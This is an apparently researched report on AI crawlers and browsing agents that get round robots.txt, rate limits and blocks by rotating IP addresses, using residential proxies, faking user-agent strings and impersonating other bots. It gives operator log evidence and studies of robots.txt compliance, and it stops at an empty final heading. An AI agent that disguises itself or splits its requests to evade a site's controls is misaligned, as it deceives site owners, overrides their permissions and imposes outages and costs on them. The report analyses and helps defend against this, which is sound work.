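# AI crawlers and agents that circumvent rate limits and per-request access controls

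## How websites limit automated requests and how one client can look like many

Artificial intelligence companies gather much of the material for their products by sending automated programs to other people's websites. Website owners limit these visits by publishing rules for robots, capping the number of pages one visitor can fetch in an hour, blocking some visitors and, since 2025, sometimes charging for each page. All of these methods depend on identifying the visitor. Some AI-related programs hide who operates them, spread their requests over many internet addresses or use another program's name, and so obtain pages that the owner meant to ration, withhold or sell. The evidence on this behaviour dates mostly from 2023 to 2026. It also bears on whether anyone can impose a metered charge on AI activity when those who would pay can avoid being counted.

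Automated visits cost websites money. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, defends automated access to the web but warns in *Keeping the Web Up Under the Weight of AI Crawlers* that careless programs can raise hosting costs, slow a site down or knock it offline. Part of the problem is the number of operators. More companies, researchers and individuals train AI than ever ran search engines, as The Scholarly Kitchen (2025), a blog on academic publishing, pointed out, and an administrator often has nobody to ask to slow down.

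### What a server receives with each request

To load a page, a client (a browser or another program) sends a request to the website's server. The server replies with the page or with a three-digit status code, such as 404 for a missing page.

Each request arrives from an IP address, the number the network uses to deliver the reply. The client cannot make one up, because the reply would then go to somebody else. Public registries record which network holds each address, so a site operator can usually tell a cloud data centre from a university or a household broadband provider. The request also includes the path of the page, and the server logs the time.

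A client can also identify itself through the user-agent string, a line of text that gives its name. *HTTP Semantics*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), says a client should send one unless its user has configured it otherwise. OpenAI's training crawler, for instance, sends a string containing the name GPTBot, a version number and a link to an explanatory page. But a client can set the string to anything. The IETF discourages software from using another product's name but sets no penalty, and a server may just assume that the user wants the page as the other program would get it. That rule is sensible for a field that servers often use to work around the quirks of particular browsers, but it makes the string a poor basis for access control. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), a study of how chatbots obtain web pages, accordingly treats the user-agent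 string as a request to software makers that nobody can enforce.

So a false name costs nothing, while a different address takes a machine or a rented connection somewhere else on the internet.

### Crawlers, assistant fetchers and browsing agents

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix et al., 2026) divides AI-related visitors into three modes of operation. A crawler follows links and downloads pages in bulk, for example to train a model or build a search index. An assistant fetcher downloads a page to answer a chatbot user's question; OpenAI's is called ChatGPT-User. A browsing agent is an AI system that operates a web browser to do a task for a user, such as filling in a form or buying something.

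Crawlers, assistant fetchers and browsing agents pose different problems for site operators. A crawler can make thousands of requests with no person waiting for any of them. An assistant fetcher makes only a few requests per question, but the questions add up. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for AI shoppers, cites network data in which crawling triggered by users grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. Browsing agents are the hardest to identify. Many control a version of Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is built on, and send its ordinary user-agent string. Some run on the user's own computer and so use the user's IP address. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, concludes that they look the same as people by user-agent string and IP address.

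A declared crawler uses the name its operator has announced and, if the operator publishes IP addresses for it, connects from those addresses. OpenAI publishes a list of addresses for each of its bots. Google publishes address ranges for its fetchers and the host name pattern they should resolve to, so a site can check whether a visitor using the name of a Google fetcher comes from Google. An undeclared crawler hides who operates it, usually by posing as an ordinary browser.

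### The controls, from weakest to strongest

Martijn Koster devised robots.txt in 1994, after automated visitors had overwhelmed Koster's own site. It is a text file that states what automated visitors may fetch from a site. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) turned the convention into a proposed internet standard, RFC 9309. A crawler that follows the standard first downloads the file and looks for a group of rules under its own name. If it finds none, it uses the group marked with an asterisk, which covers all other crawlers. It then compares the path it wants with the "allow" and "disallow" lines in that group and follows the line with the longest matching path.

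Every step of that procedure happens on the crawler's side. The operator chooses the crawler's name, and the crawler looks up the rules for that name and either follows them or doesn't. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and that an owner who needs real control should require a login. Under the standard, a crawler may treat the whole site as open if its request for robots.txt returns an error in the 400 range, but it must stay out if the error is in the 500 range. The refusal and "too many requests" codes described below are both in the 400 range, so a site that uses them to block a crawler from reading robots.txt has, under the letter of the standard, given it no rules to follow.

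Website owners still use robots.txt heavily. Calvano (2025) found in *AI Bots and Robots.txt* that almost 21% of the thousand most popular sites had rules naming GPTBot by July 2025. Some owners also add a "Crawl-delay" line, which by convention gives the number of seconds to wait between requests. RFC 9309 does not define this line but lets crawlers interpret additional ones. Anthropic supports Crawl-delay and calls it non-standard.

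Companies disagree about whether robots.txt covers assistant fetchers. OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each visit. The marketing news site PPC Land reported that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed wording that had made ChatGPT-User subject to the rules. Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file, and PPC Land puts the newer Google-Agent in the same class. Anthropic lets sites block its fetcher, Claude-User, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs*.

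Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* argues for exempting fetchers. It distinguishes refusing bulk scraping from using a file to govern what software may look up for one person's question, which it says changes how the web works. The argument is persuasive for a single request, since a browser does much the same. It is weaker for many requests together, because the server does the same work whoever started each visit, and Fayolle and colleagues note that such traffic often brings no reader who might see an advertisement. The argument also gives fetchers no reason to hide their names.

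On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced plans to honour a new shared line in robots.txt, drafted by Anthropic's Kevin Kelley, that lets a site opt out of AI training at every participating company. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* explains that the line expresses a preference about how content is used and does not control fetching. Of the four companies, only Anthropic had begun to implement it, according to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*.

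The first control that the server itself applies is a per-client limit, which caps the requests from one identity, usually one IP address, in a given time. A client that exceeds the limit receives status code 429, "Too Many Requests", sometimes with the time to wait before trying again. In *Additional HTTP Status Codes*, Nottingham and Fielding (2012) give the example of a site that allows 50 requests an hour per logged-in user, and they deliberately do not specify how a server identifies users or counts requests. They also warn that answering a flood of requests with 429s uses resources, so an overloaded server may do better to drop connections.

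A 403 status code means the server understood the request but refuses to fulfil it, however slowly the client sends requests. Operators use it to block particular client names, addresses or whole networks.

A site can return status code 402, "payment required", when a client must pay for a page. The IETF's standard still reserves the code for future use, though some sites have begun to send it to crawlers. An operator can refuse a request on suspicion alone, but charging for one requires knowing more about the client, because someone has to agree to pay.

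### The arithmetic of splitting requests

If a site with one million pages allows each address 60 requests an hour, a crawler with one address needs about 16,667 hours, or 694 days, to copy it. In general, copying *N* pages with *k* addresses takes *N* / (*r* × *k*) hours, where *r* is the hourly request limit per address. The same crawl would therefore take about 29 days with 24 addresses and one day with 695. With 100,000 addresses, each has to fetch only ten pages. At one page a minute, they finish in ten minutes, and each uses a sixth of its hourly allowance.

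Tightening the limit does little to stop a crawler that spreads its requests across many addresses. If the operator cuts the allowance to six pages an hour per address, the crawler's hundred thousand addresses, evenly paced, can still fetch a million pages in 100 minutes. Meanwhile, a person reading the site reaches the limit at the seventh page in an hour, and the staff of an office that shares one address reach it sooner.

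The operator might notice the surge, since a million requests in ten minutes is nearly 1,700 a second. A crawler can avoid that by spreading the requests over a week, which brings the rate below two a second, with each address making one or two requests a day.

A website can also limit requests by counting something other than addresses. A cap on the whole server's traffic doesn't require telling clients apart, but once a crawler has used it up, readers get the 429 as well. A cookie is a small token that the server gives a client to recognise it later, but a client that discards the cookie looks new. Requiring accounts works, but it puts public pages behind a login. Counting by network is more promising, because it groups all the addresses that a crawler rents in one data centre.

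Residential proxy services get around that last measure by sending a customer's requests through the internet connections of private homes. Each request reaches the website from a household's address instead of the customer's, on a network that many ordinary readers also use.

EFF recommends that site owners use targeted rate limits but concedes that these become difficult when an operator spreads its crawlers over many IP addresses. Spreading requests this way hides their common source only if nothing but the address links them. Fingerprinting, which recognises a client by its technical or behavioural traits instead of the name it gives, can sometimes link requests from different addresses.

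### Five behaviours that reports run together

News reports and complaints from site owners often say an AI company is "bypassing" a site's controls. That word can refer to any of five behaviours, which defeat different controls.

Ignoring robots.txt involves no deception and doesn't bypass any other control. A crawler that fetches disallowed pages may be rude, but if it uses its real name and published addresses, the operator can count its requests, slow them down or block them the same day.

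Changing the user-agent string defeats every rule that identifies crawlers by name, including a robots.txt group for GPTBot, a 403 response to GPTBot and a fee charged only to declared crawlers. It does not defeat a limit per IP address. A company that replaces its crawler's name with Chrome's is being deceptive. Browsing agents are a murkier case, because an agent that drives Chromium and sends Chromium's string identifies the browser accurately but does not disclose who is operating it. *Get In, Decide, Prove* recounts a dispute centred on such an omission by a shopping agent working inside its users' accounts, in which a federal appeals court vacated a retailer's preliminary injunction in August 2026.

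Rotating IP addresses defeats the per-client limit and any blocklist of addresses. Large crawlers ordinarily use many addresses, and OpenAI and Google publish theirs. If a crawler identifies itself by name, a site can also total its requests across all its addresses. Rotation therefore hides the total only when the operator also changes or drops the name.

Impersonation means using another crawler's name, such as Googlebot's, to get the exemptions that sites grant to visitors they want. It is always deceptive. Sites can detect it fairly easily when the real operator publishes its IP addresses. If nobody checks, impersonation also makes a site's logs unreliable, because requests labeled "GPTBot" may come from somebody else's crawler.

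The fifth behaviour is buying pages from a third party. The buyer sends the site no requests, so the site's controls and per-request charges don't apply to it. The seller may have had permission or may have used the methods above. Any deception was the seller's, though the buyer may have known about it. A chatbot can also use a page in an answer without buying it or visiting the site at that moment, since some chatbots may draw on an existing search index.

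### The norms of polite crawling

EFF recommends three practices for anyone who runs a crawler. The crawler should follow robots.txt where possible, whether the site asks it to slow down, avoid some paths or not crawl at all. It should send a clearly labelled user-agent string that gives its operator, its purpose and a means of contact. The operator should also give site owners a way to report problems and to ask for a pause, a rate cap or an exclusion. In *HTTP Semantics*, the IETF similarly recommends that robots send a working email address with their requests.

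These norms depend on bots identifying themselves honestly. An IETF working group called Web Bot Auth is developing a way for bots to identify themselves cryptographically, which would make their identities hard to forge. EFF (2026) opposes that part of the group's work. It accepts that AI bots can take sites offline, but it expects site owners to use verified identity to block competitors, critics and anyone who has not paid, which would hurt archivists and researchers, among others. *FP-Agent* raises the more practical problem that some browsing agents do not identify themselves, so a voluntary scheme misses them. A site could refuse every automated visitor without a signature, as EFF fears, but it would first have to distinguish unsigned agents from people.

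## What site operators report from their logs

In July 2024 Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, sent nearly a million requests in a day to the repair-guide website iFixit. Kyle Wiens, iFixit's chief executive, complained publicly and sent a reporter the server logs. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic AI Scraper Hits iFixit’s Website a Million Times in a Day*, the logs showed thousands of requests a minute for several hours. iFixit's terms of service already prohibited training AI on its content without permission. Anthropic sent the reporter a blog post that said site owners who want to keep ClaudeBot out must disallow it in robots.txt. iFixit added such a rule for Anthropic's crawlers that week.

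A million requests a day averages under twelve a second, though according to the logs they came in denser bursts. Wiens objected to the demands on iFixit's technical staff as well as to the copying. But the crawler identified itself as ClaudeBot, so Wiens knew which company to blame, and iFixit could list the crawler in robots.txt, limit its request rate or block it. The site has millions of pages, so ClaudeBot may not have fetched any page twice.

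### Crowds of addresses that make one or two requests each

Most of the later complaints are about visitors that look like ordinary browsers. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, had for years capped the number of requests from each IP address, but its editor, Jonathan Corbet (2025), reported in *Fighting the AI scraperbot scourge* that the cap had stopped helping much. Some crawlers stayed under it by using many addresses in one small network, and LWN could slow those down by treating each block of 256 neighbouring addresses as a single visitor. But the traffic increasingly came from millions of addresses worldwide, each making at most two or three requests a week.

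Corbet could still see that many of these addresses were coordinated. Their requests went through a sorted list of LWN's pages in order, and no address appeared twice in the sequence. Independent readers would not do that, so this is unusually good evidence that one operator controlled a large number of addresses, though it doesn't identify the operator.

In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, Drew DeVault (March 2025) described a more extreme case at SourceHut, a service that hosts software projects. Requests came from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly residential and in unrelated networks, and no address made more than one request in any period DeVault tried to measure. No per-client limit can catch this, because even the strictest limit must allow each client one request. The crawlers also asked for pages that take a lot of computing to produce, such as line-by-line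 histories of source files. SourceHut had dozens of brief outages a week, and DeVault was spending between a fifth and all of each working week on countermeasures.

A month later, the wiki of OpenWrt, an open-source operating system for routers, came under heavy load for several days. In *Wiki under heavy load by new wave of scrapers*, Baptiste Jonglez (2025) told the wiki's administrators that the requests came from a huge number of home IP addresses, mostly in Brazil. Most of the user-agent strings looked legitimate, but some were for Windows 98 and Internet Explorer 6. Hardly anyone still uses either, so a program was probably picking the strings from a list. Slashdot's *How the FSF Sysadmins are Blocking Botnets with reaction* reports that a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, hit one of the Free Software Foundation's systems for six months of 2025 from about five million IP addresses.

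Daily counts of addresses passed one million in 2026. Early in the year Corbet reported 1.6 million addresses at LWN since the previous morning. On another day, when about 250,000 addresses were attacking LWN, the Dutch software developer Bert Hubert searched his own logs for addresses that posed as a browser and made exactly one request in 24 hours. He found up to 250,000 a day. His count is useful because it comes from a different server and uses a stated rule. The rule will also catch some real people, but a browser normally makes several requests to open a page, since it fetches images and other files as well as the text. Hubert ruled out feed readers because they check a site far more than once a day.

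OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made world map, tried blocking IP addresses one by one. Its operations team, posting as osm_tech, said that its blocking software became a bottleneck beyond 100,000 addresses. Kazazi (2026), in *Operations/Minutes/2026-03-05*, records that an administrator had nevertheless blocked more than 100,000, most of them residential and many in Vietnam. The team decided to drop the list because the addresses kept changing. It wanted to block the traffic by its technical traits instead, but had to let the traffic in to observe them. Larger organisations have the staff for this sort of work. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026) reports that the foundation blocks or slows down about 25% of automated requests.

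The same pattern appears on small sites. The owner of a private server used by a few friends (vulpinecitrus.info, 2026) counted 5.0 million requests from 2.04 million IP addresses over 24 hours in April 2026, or about two and a half requests per address. Some addresses sent far more, including one in Microsoft's network that made 150,483 requests and one in Google's that made 80,314. An ordinary per-client limit would have stopped both, but together they made less than 5% of the requests. The figures depend on the owner's bot-detection software, which may have misclassified some visitors.

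In May 2026, one or more crawlers copied investigations from the English-language site of Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism. Qurium's *Exposing Opaque Scraping Infrastructure Targeting Public-Interest Journalism* reports that the requests came from 1.35 million addresses in more than 7,300 networks over about 23 hours. More than three quarters of the addresses appeared only once. Within weeks, a more concentrated wave hit LWN. Corbet estimated it at 1.3 million addresses in a couple of hours.

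In October 2026, Fiona Spooner, who runs customer revenue at the *Financial Times*, told a conference that one account had tried to open about a million articles in eight hours from roughly 700,000 addresses, as Digiday's *The transatlantic push to rein in stealth bots is gathering pace* reports. That is about 35 requests a second overall, but an average of only 1.4 requests per address over the eight hours. A limit on each address would have missed this, but a limit on each account would have caught it almost at once, because no subscriber reads that many articles. The newspaper can count requests by account because it has a paywall. LWN, SourceHut and OpenStreetMap let people read without logging in, so they have to find another way to link the requests.

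These totals do not measure how many machines took part. A household's IP address can change from day to day, and a proxy service can route one customer's requests through many home connections.

### How the traffic at kernel.org changed with each defence

Konstantin Ryabitsev administers kernel.org, which hosts the Linux source code and decades of its developers' emails. In mid-2024, in a thread that Corbet started, Ryabitsev estimated that AI bots made up more than 95% of the traffic to kernel.org's services. Some of the bots used user-agent strings that named large companies, and others used those of ordinary browsers.

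By March 2025 Ryabitsev, posting as Ryabitsev-Prime, had listed a series of defences that worked for a while. Administrators first limited requests from each address, so the crawlers' operators switched to public cloud services, which rent out many addresses. Administrators then banned crawlers by user-agent string, and the operators adopted a generic one. Limiting requests per string never worked very well, and the operators began to vary their strings. Finally, administrators banned whole networks, including the cloud providers', and requests began to arrive from home connections. By then kernel.org was receiving visits from tens of thousands of addresses around the world, with varied and fairly recent browser names and no more than one or two requests from each address.

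Ryabitsev was sure that these visitors were bots because of what they read. He argues that nobody suddenly takes an interest in random code changes from five years ago or a mailing-list discussion from nine years ago. That reasoning works for a crowd but not for a single visitor, because a real person occasionally follows a link to an old discussion, and a server has to decide on each request as it arrives.

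The sequence is good evidence of adaptation because each change defeated the rule that came before it. A crawler operator who only wanted to download faster would have reason to rent more servers, but would gain nothing by dropping the crawler's name or varying its browser string unless a site was using them to refuse requests. Home connections cost more to rent than cloud servers, so there is little point in using them until sites start to block cloud servers.

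Other operators describe similar behavior. The clients that OpenStreetMap's administrators caught all used the user-agent strings of old browsers, and Kazazi notes that they have since switched to newer ones to get past the block. Jon Roberts, chief innovation officer of the magazine publisher People Inc., told Digiday's conference that crawlers first come under their own names, then anonymously, then posing as people, then posing as Google's crawler, and finally through home internet connections. People Inc. spent months blocking them one at a time before giving up on that approach.

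None of this proves that the same operators kept coming back. Suppose nine crawlers visit a site under their own names and a tenth poses as a browser. If the site bans the nine, all of its remaining crawler traffic is disguised, even though the tenth crawler hasn't changed its behavior. This could explain part of what happened at kernel.org, where disguised bots were already present in 2024. New crawlers that used home connections from the start could explain more of it. Ryabitsev's post doesn't give dates or counts for the individual steps, so readers can't check whether disguised traffic rose by as much as named traffic fell.

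It is also possible that no crawler operator studied kernel.org. A company that sells scraping as a service may change IP addresses and browser names automatically whenever any website refuses a request. Its customers would then get past each new defence without knowing it existed. The result for the site owner would be the same, but the difference matters for assigning blame.

The computing load from scrapers has kept growing. Slashdot's *AI's 'Creepy' Crawlers Criticized by Linux Foundation's IT Infrastructure Director* (2026) quotes Ryabitsev as saying that August that, at any moment, fourteen processor cores did nothing but turn code changes into web pages. This work for scrapers took more computing than all legitimate use of the service.

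### The survey of libraries, museums and archives

People who run software projects know one another and complain in the same places, so their accounts might exaggerate how common the problem is. In April 2025 the GLAM-E Lab, a joint project of the University of Exeter and New York University's law school, surveyed a different group by sending a short questionnaire to mailing lists for galleries, libraries, archives and museums. Michael Weinberg's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (2025) reports answers from 43 institutions in Europe, North America and Oceania, along with 17 follow-up interviews by video or email.

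Of the 43 institutions, 39 had seen traffic rise. Of those 39, 27 attributed the increase at least partly to bots, seven thought bots might be responsible, three did not think so and two could not tell. Thirty-two of the 43 were taking measures against bots. These shares probably overstate the problem in the sector as a whole because, as Weinberg warns, institutions having trouble with bots had more reason to reply. Some respondents had detected bots but found that they made no real difference.

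Respondents described short bursts of traffic in interviews. One collection normally had about 500 visits a day, but roughly once a month that rose to about 10,000. At another site, a burst took the server from under a quarter of its capacity to full capacity. Staff restarted the server, but it was immediately overloaded again. The bots moved on about half an hour after the burst began. A third institution had a burst like this every day, lasting about three minutes. Respondents reported hundreds of thousands or even millions of IP addresses, which were often well behaved individually.

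Nearly all the interviewees mentioned changing robots.txt to keep bots out, and none said that this had significantly reduced traffic. Weinberg concludes that many AI crawlers ignore the file. The interviews can't quite establish that, because traffic could stay high even if every crawler named in the file obeyed it, as long as enough other crawlers hid their names or weren't listed. That possibility is consistent with respondents' impression that bigger and better-established companies tended to name their crawlers accurately.

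Many institutions also knew little about how much of their traffic was automated before the trouble started. Popular visitor-counting tools exclude known bots, and for years nobody had asked for the figure. One collection first reported a million visits for March 2025, then cut the number to 125,000 after filtering out suspected bots. A few institutions noticed a surge of bots as early as 2021, while others didn't notice one until 2025.

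### Who sends the traffic, and what for

The survey shows how easily bot traffic in general can be reported as AI bot traffic. The questionnaire asked institutions whether they attributed their extra traffic to "bot traffic", but Weinberg's summary says that 27 of them attributed it to bots gathering AI training data. The questionnaire's title and introduction mentioned AI, so respondents may well have understood the question that way, but they did not say so in their answers. The same report calls attribution "more art than science".

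Administrators often admit, when pressed, that they cannot prove AI companies are behind the bots. Corbet wrote in a 2025 article that the bots were "seemingly" feeding AI training, but admitted that he had no specific examples of the secretive companies he suspected. When a reader later asked which AI company was behind an attack on LWN, Corbet replied that there was no way to know who wanted the data, though he suspected that a company selling access to home connections had carried out the attack. Jonglez, at OpenWrt, was "pretty certain" that AI companies were paying for such connections but had no direct evidence.

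Evasive behaviour alone is weak evidence that AI is involved, because site operators encountered it before ChatGPT was released. DeVault recalls that people who used SourceHut's free computing service to mine cryptocurrency also adapted to each defence. In a comment under Corbet's article, a developer who helps sites resist scraping recalls that Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, published its defences in 2010 and later had to change them because scrapers had adapted.

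The material the crawlers take is a better clue. Old kernel discussions and the history of every line in a program are useful to somebody collecting text in bulk for a language model or building a search index, but not to a business that monitors competitors' prices. Named AI crawlers visit many of the same sites, which at least shows that AI companies want this material. Krebs on Security (2025) also reports that experts link a glut of home internet connections for hire to large-scale data collection for AI projects.

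An administrator called algernon described the closest thing to a test in a reply to Ryabitsev. When algernon limited the rate of known bots or served them a static page, they seemed to come back in disguise. Algernon then began sending the bots that still identified themselves into an endless maze of nonsense pages that took little computing power to generate. Algernon also sent crawlers from the Chinese company Alibaba there, recognising them by their address range because they never identified themselves. The disguised visitors from scattered addresses then nearly disappeared and, at the time of the post, had stayed away for two months. The timing is hard to explain if those visitors were unrelated to the bots in the maze. This suggests that some operators run both recognisable and disguised crawlers, and rely on the disguised ones when a site limits the others. But this is a single site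 with no comparison, and the disguised crawlers might have left for other reasons. Alibaba is also the only company that algernon names, so the post does not show whose crawlers had come back in disguise.

Crawlers also fetch the same things repeatedly, which is harder to explain. In a thread started by luis_in_brief in early 2026, LWN described attacks in which more than a million addresses repeatedly downloaded twenty-year-old articles within a few hours. In the same thread, OpenStreetMap complained that scrapers were collecting map data from its web pages, although it publishes all of that data as a free weekly download. The thread also includes a second-hand story from Wikimedia about a client that downloaded a file every minute, always from the same address, although Wikimedia produces a new version only once a month.

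A company assembling training data needs to fetch an old article only once. In early 2025, LWN had more than 750,000 articles, comments and other items, plus several hundred thousand archived emails. The mid-2026 wave involved at least 1.3 million requests, since each address made at least one. Allowing for some growth and some wasted requests, a well-organised crawler could have copied nearly the entire site in those two hours and had no reason to return.

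The repeated downloads may come from many companies each making their own copy. Corbet noted in 2025 that they did not seem to share what they collected, so dozens of separate crawlers would produce dozens of copies. That explains repetition over a year better than it explains requests from a million addresses in two hours, which look more like a single crawling job. Assistant fetchers also download pages again for each question, but chatbot users are unlikely to need LWN's articles in list order.

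Carelessness likely explains much of this behavior. A general-purpose crawler follows links without checking whether a site offers its whole database as a single file. Even the Wikimedia client fits this explanation, because it was not disguised. OpenStreetMap's administrators thought that many of the requests they received came from "vibe coding", in which people have an AI system write a program and may barely look at the result. One address was sending their place-search service 1,800 requests a second. If the administrators are right, some of this load comes from programs written by AI, not from AI companies collecting data.

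Resale could also account for many repeat requests. If a scraping company fetches a page anew for every customer who orders it, the website serves the page once per customer. Digiday's *Another AI threat emerges for publishers* cites a count of 21 vendors that sell publishers' content to more than 70 companies. AI developers use the content for their models, finance firms want news and data, and retailers want prices, so one vendor's requests may serve AI and other purposes on the same day.

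Some of this traffic may not be data collection. A deliberate attempt to knock a site offline can look the same as scraping in a log. While LWN was under attack in mid-2026, an administrator of Blender Artists, a 3D graphics forum, reported that the forum was receiving up to 3.7 million requests an hour. The administrator first suspected AI scraping but came to think the traffic looked more like a deliberate attempt to take the site down.

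AI data collection still seems the most likely purpose of most of the bulk copying of old text, because few other buyers would want so much of it. This judgement applies to the traffic as a whole and does not justify blaming a particular company for a particular wave. The name in a server log may be false, and the address may belong to a household whose connection somebody else is renting. OpenStreetMap's administrators could not trace requests to the software that relays them through people's phones, because the clients sent faked headers. Qurium examined how the addresses rotated and found a pattern consistent with the methods of NetNut, an Israeli company that sells such connections, but could not tell who had ordered the copying.

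## Controlled experiments on whether crawlers obey robots.txt

A server log records which pages a crawler fetched, but not whether robots.txt affected its behavior. A crawler that never fetches a forbidden page may have read the rule, or it may never have found the page. Researchers can learn more by changing the file and observing how crawlers respond, or by building a site that forbids all crawling and recording which crawlers fetch its pages anyway.

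Kim and colleagues at Duke University (2025) ran the first large-scale controlled experiment on whether crawlers obey robots.txt. They collected 40 days of logs from 36 of the university's websites, where 130 bots identified themselves and many other visitors did not. On one busy site, they also posted four increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The first was a baseline, the second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between requests, the third allowed them into only one section of the site, and the fourth banned them altogether.

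Average compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.618 when robots.txt set a crawl delay, 0.314 when it permitted only one section of the site, and 0.261 when it imposed a full ban. AI search crawlers, which gather pages for AI search products, rarely requested robots.txt, and without reading it they could comply only by chance.

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. This makes commercial sense, since a crawler that slows down still gets every page eventually, while one that obeys a full ban gets nothing. But the averages may exaggerate the effect, because a bot can satisfy the milder rules by accident, whereas fetching any page violates a full ban. A bot that visits once a day passes the crawl-delay test whether or not it has read the rule, and one that fetches pages from across the site will sometimes request permitted ones.

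### How a fast crawler can get a perfect score

To measure compliance with the crawl delay, Kim and colleagues treated every combination of network, IP address and user-agent string as a separate client. They put each client's requests in order of time and measured the gaps between them. The score for a client is

*C* = (number of gaps of at least 30 seconds) / (total number of gaps)

A client that makes *n* requests has *n* − 1 gaps between them. If it makes only one request, it has no gaps and the formula gives 0/0, so the researchers counted such clients as fully compliant, with *C* = 1. This is reasonable for a single client, because it can't return too soon if it never returns, but it goes wrong when one crawler appears in the log as many clients.

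Here are four ways for a crawler to copy 1,000 pages, using the same user-agent string throughout:

| How the crawler sends its requests | Time taken | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One address, one request a second | 17 minutes | 0 |
| One address, one request every 30 seconds | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1.0 |
| 300 addresses in rotation, ten requests a second in total | 100 seconds | 1.0 |
| 1,000 addresses, one request each, all within a second | 1 second | 1.0 |

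The fastest crawler in the table puts a thousand times as much load on the server per second as the first, yet gets a perfect score. Excluding clients that make only one request would not fix this. If the crawler rotates through 300 addresses, each makes three or four requests, 30 seconds apart, so the crawler still scores 1.0 while sending ten requests a second. Even with a single address, it would be counted as 1,000 clients if it changed its user-agent string with every request.

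The one-request visitors that DeVault described at SourceHut would all have scored 1.0, so the crawl-delay average of 0.618 is probably too high as a measure of how many bots slow down for a site. The size of the error depends on how many crawlers used several addresses, which honest crawlers also do. Grouping requests by name would correct the score for crawlers that identify themselves, but not for one that poses as Chrome, because its requests would be mixed with those of human readers.

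Per-client limits have the same weakness as the score, and so does any charge that depends on how much a client has already fetched. If a site gives each client ten free pages and then charges one cent per page, copying 1,000 pages costs $9.90 from one address and nothing when split evenly across 100 addresses. Charging from the first page removes that saving, because the total is the same however the crawler divides its requests. But the site then needs somebody to pay for every request, even from a visitor that looks like a reader opening one article.

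### Two test sites that banned AI crawlers

For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), Liu, Luo and colleagues at the University of California San Diego built two small websites. One site's robots.txt banned all crawlers, and the other's banned AI crawlers individually by name. The researchers linked to both sites from their own pages and waited for crawlers to visit from September 2024 to March 2025. They identified visitors by user-agent string and checked the addresses against the operators' published lists or, where there was no list, against other people's reports of the same crawler.

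Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven of them obeyed robots.txt, including OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and the crawlers of Amazon, Apple and Meta. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, downloaded robots.txt and then fetched forbidden pages. ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's assistant fetcher, visited once and did not request robots.txt. The visit came from an OpenAI address, but the team could not explain it because none of them had asked ChatGPT to visit.

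Assistant fetchers rarely visit a site without a user's prompt, so in November 2024 Liu and colleagues asked the chatbots of OpenAI and Meta to open their test pages. Both companies' own fetchers read robots.txt and did not fetch the pages. Outside developers can also publish apps inside ChatGPT, and some of these fetch pages through the developers' own servers. Among the 5,000 most popular apps, the researchers found 23 distinct third-party fetchers. Twenty never requested robots.txt. Of the other three, one usually skipped it, one requested it incorrectly because of a bug, and one read and obeyed it. A ChatGPT user could therefore often have used an app to get a page that OpenAI's own fetcher did not retrieve.

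A ban by name works only if the site has the right name. Meta's documentation called its assistant fetcher Meta-ExternalFetcher, but Liu and colleagues never saw that name. The fetcher used two other names, which Meta also used for collecting training data, so a site owner who banned only the documented name would not have banned the fetcher. Violation counts also depend on how many sites ban a crawler, since a crawler that few sites ban has few bans to break. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* makes this point about newer agents, whose low counts may only mean that they are little known.

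### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The California figure of seven out of nine and the Duke average of 0.261 measure different things. Liu and colleagues counted AI crawlers, most of them run by large companies with a reputation to protect. The bots in the Duke logs were a much more mixed group that included headless browsers (browsers that a program runs without a visible window). The California figure is also based on a yes or no for each crawler, while Duke's is an average of scores. A busy university site also has far more pages to fetch than a new site with a little text and a few pictures, so a crawler has far more chances to break a rule there.

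The results for AI search crawlers are harder to reconcile. Kim and colleagues reported that these crawlers rarely checked robots.txt, but Liu and colleagues included Amazon's and Apple's crawlers and OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot in that category, and all three obeyed. Caching may explain a little of the difference, since the standard lets a crawler reuse its copy of the file for up to a day, but it seems more likely that different crawlers visited the two studies' sites. Of the 21 names on Liu and colleagues' list that belong to real AI crawlers, 12 never appeared at the test sites in six months. These included the search crawlers of Perplexity and You.com, so the study doesn't show how those two respond to a ban.

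The studies agree that crawlers that disobey robots.txt often haven't read it. Among the crawlers that Liu and colleagues tested, only Bytespider clearly read a ban and then ignored it. Whether a crawler read the ban matters when someone accuses its company of defying a site owner's wishes, but the crawler fetches the banned pages either way.

Both studies mostly describe crawlers that give their names, because a researcher can't score a crawler without knowing which requests belong to it. If a company runs one crawler under its own name and another under Chrome's, the named one can obey robots.txt perfectly while the other fetches the forbidden pages. Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, reported a similar case in August 2025. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new consent protocol, Cloudflare caught Perplexity fetching pages under undeclared names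 from sites that had banned its declared crawler. Waiting for visitors also reveals little about browsing agents, because they go where their users send them. Fayolle and colleagues recorded unsolicited visits for four months in early 2026 and found no clear match for any of the agents they were studying.

Averages for named crawlers therefore probably overstate how well AI crawlers in general obey robots.txt, because an operator that intends to ignore a ban has good reason to hide its crawler's identity. Neither study provides a way to estimate the size of this bias, and sampling more named bots would not help.

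### Repeat measurements in 2026

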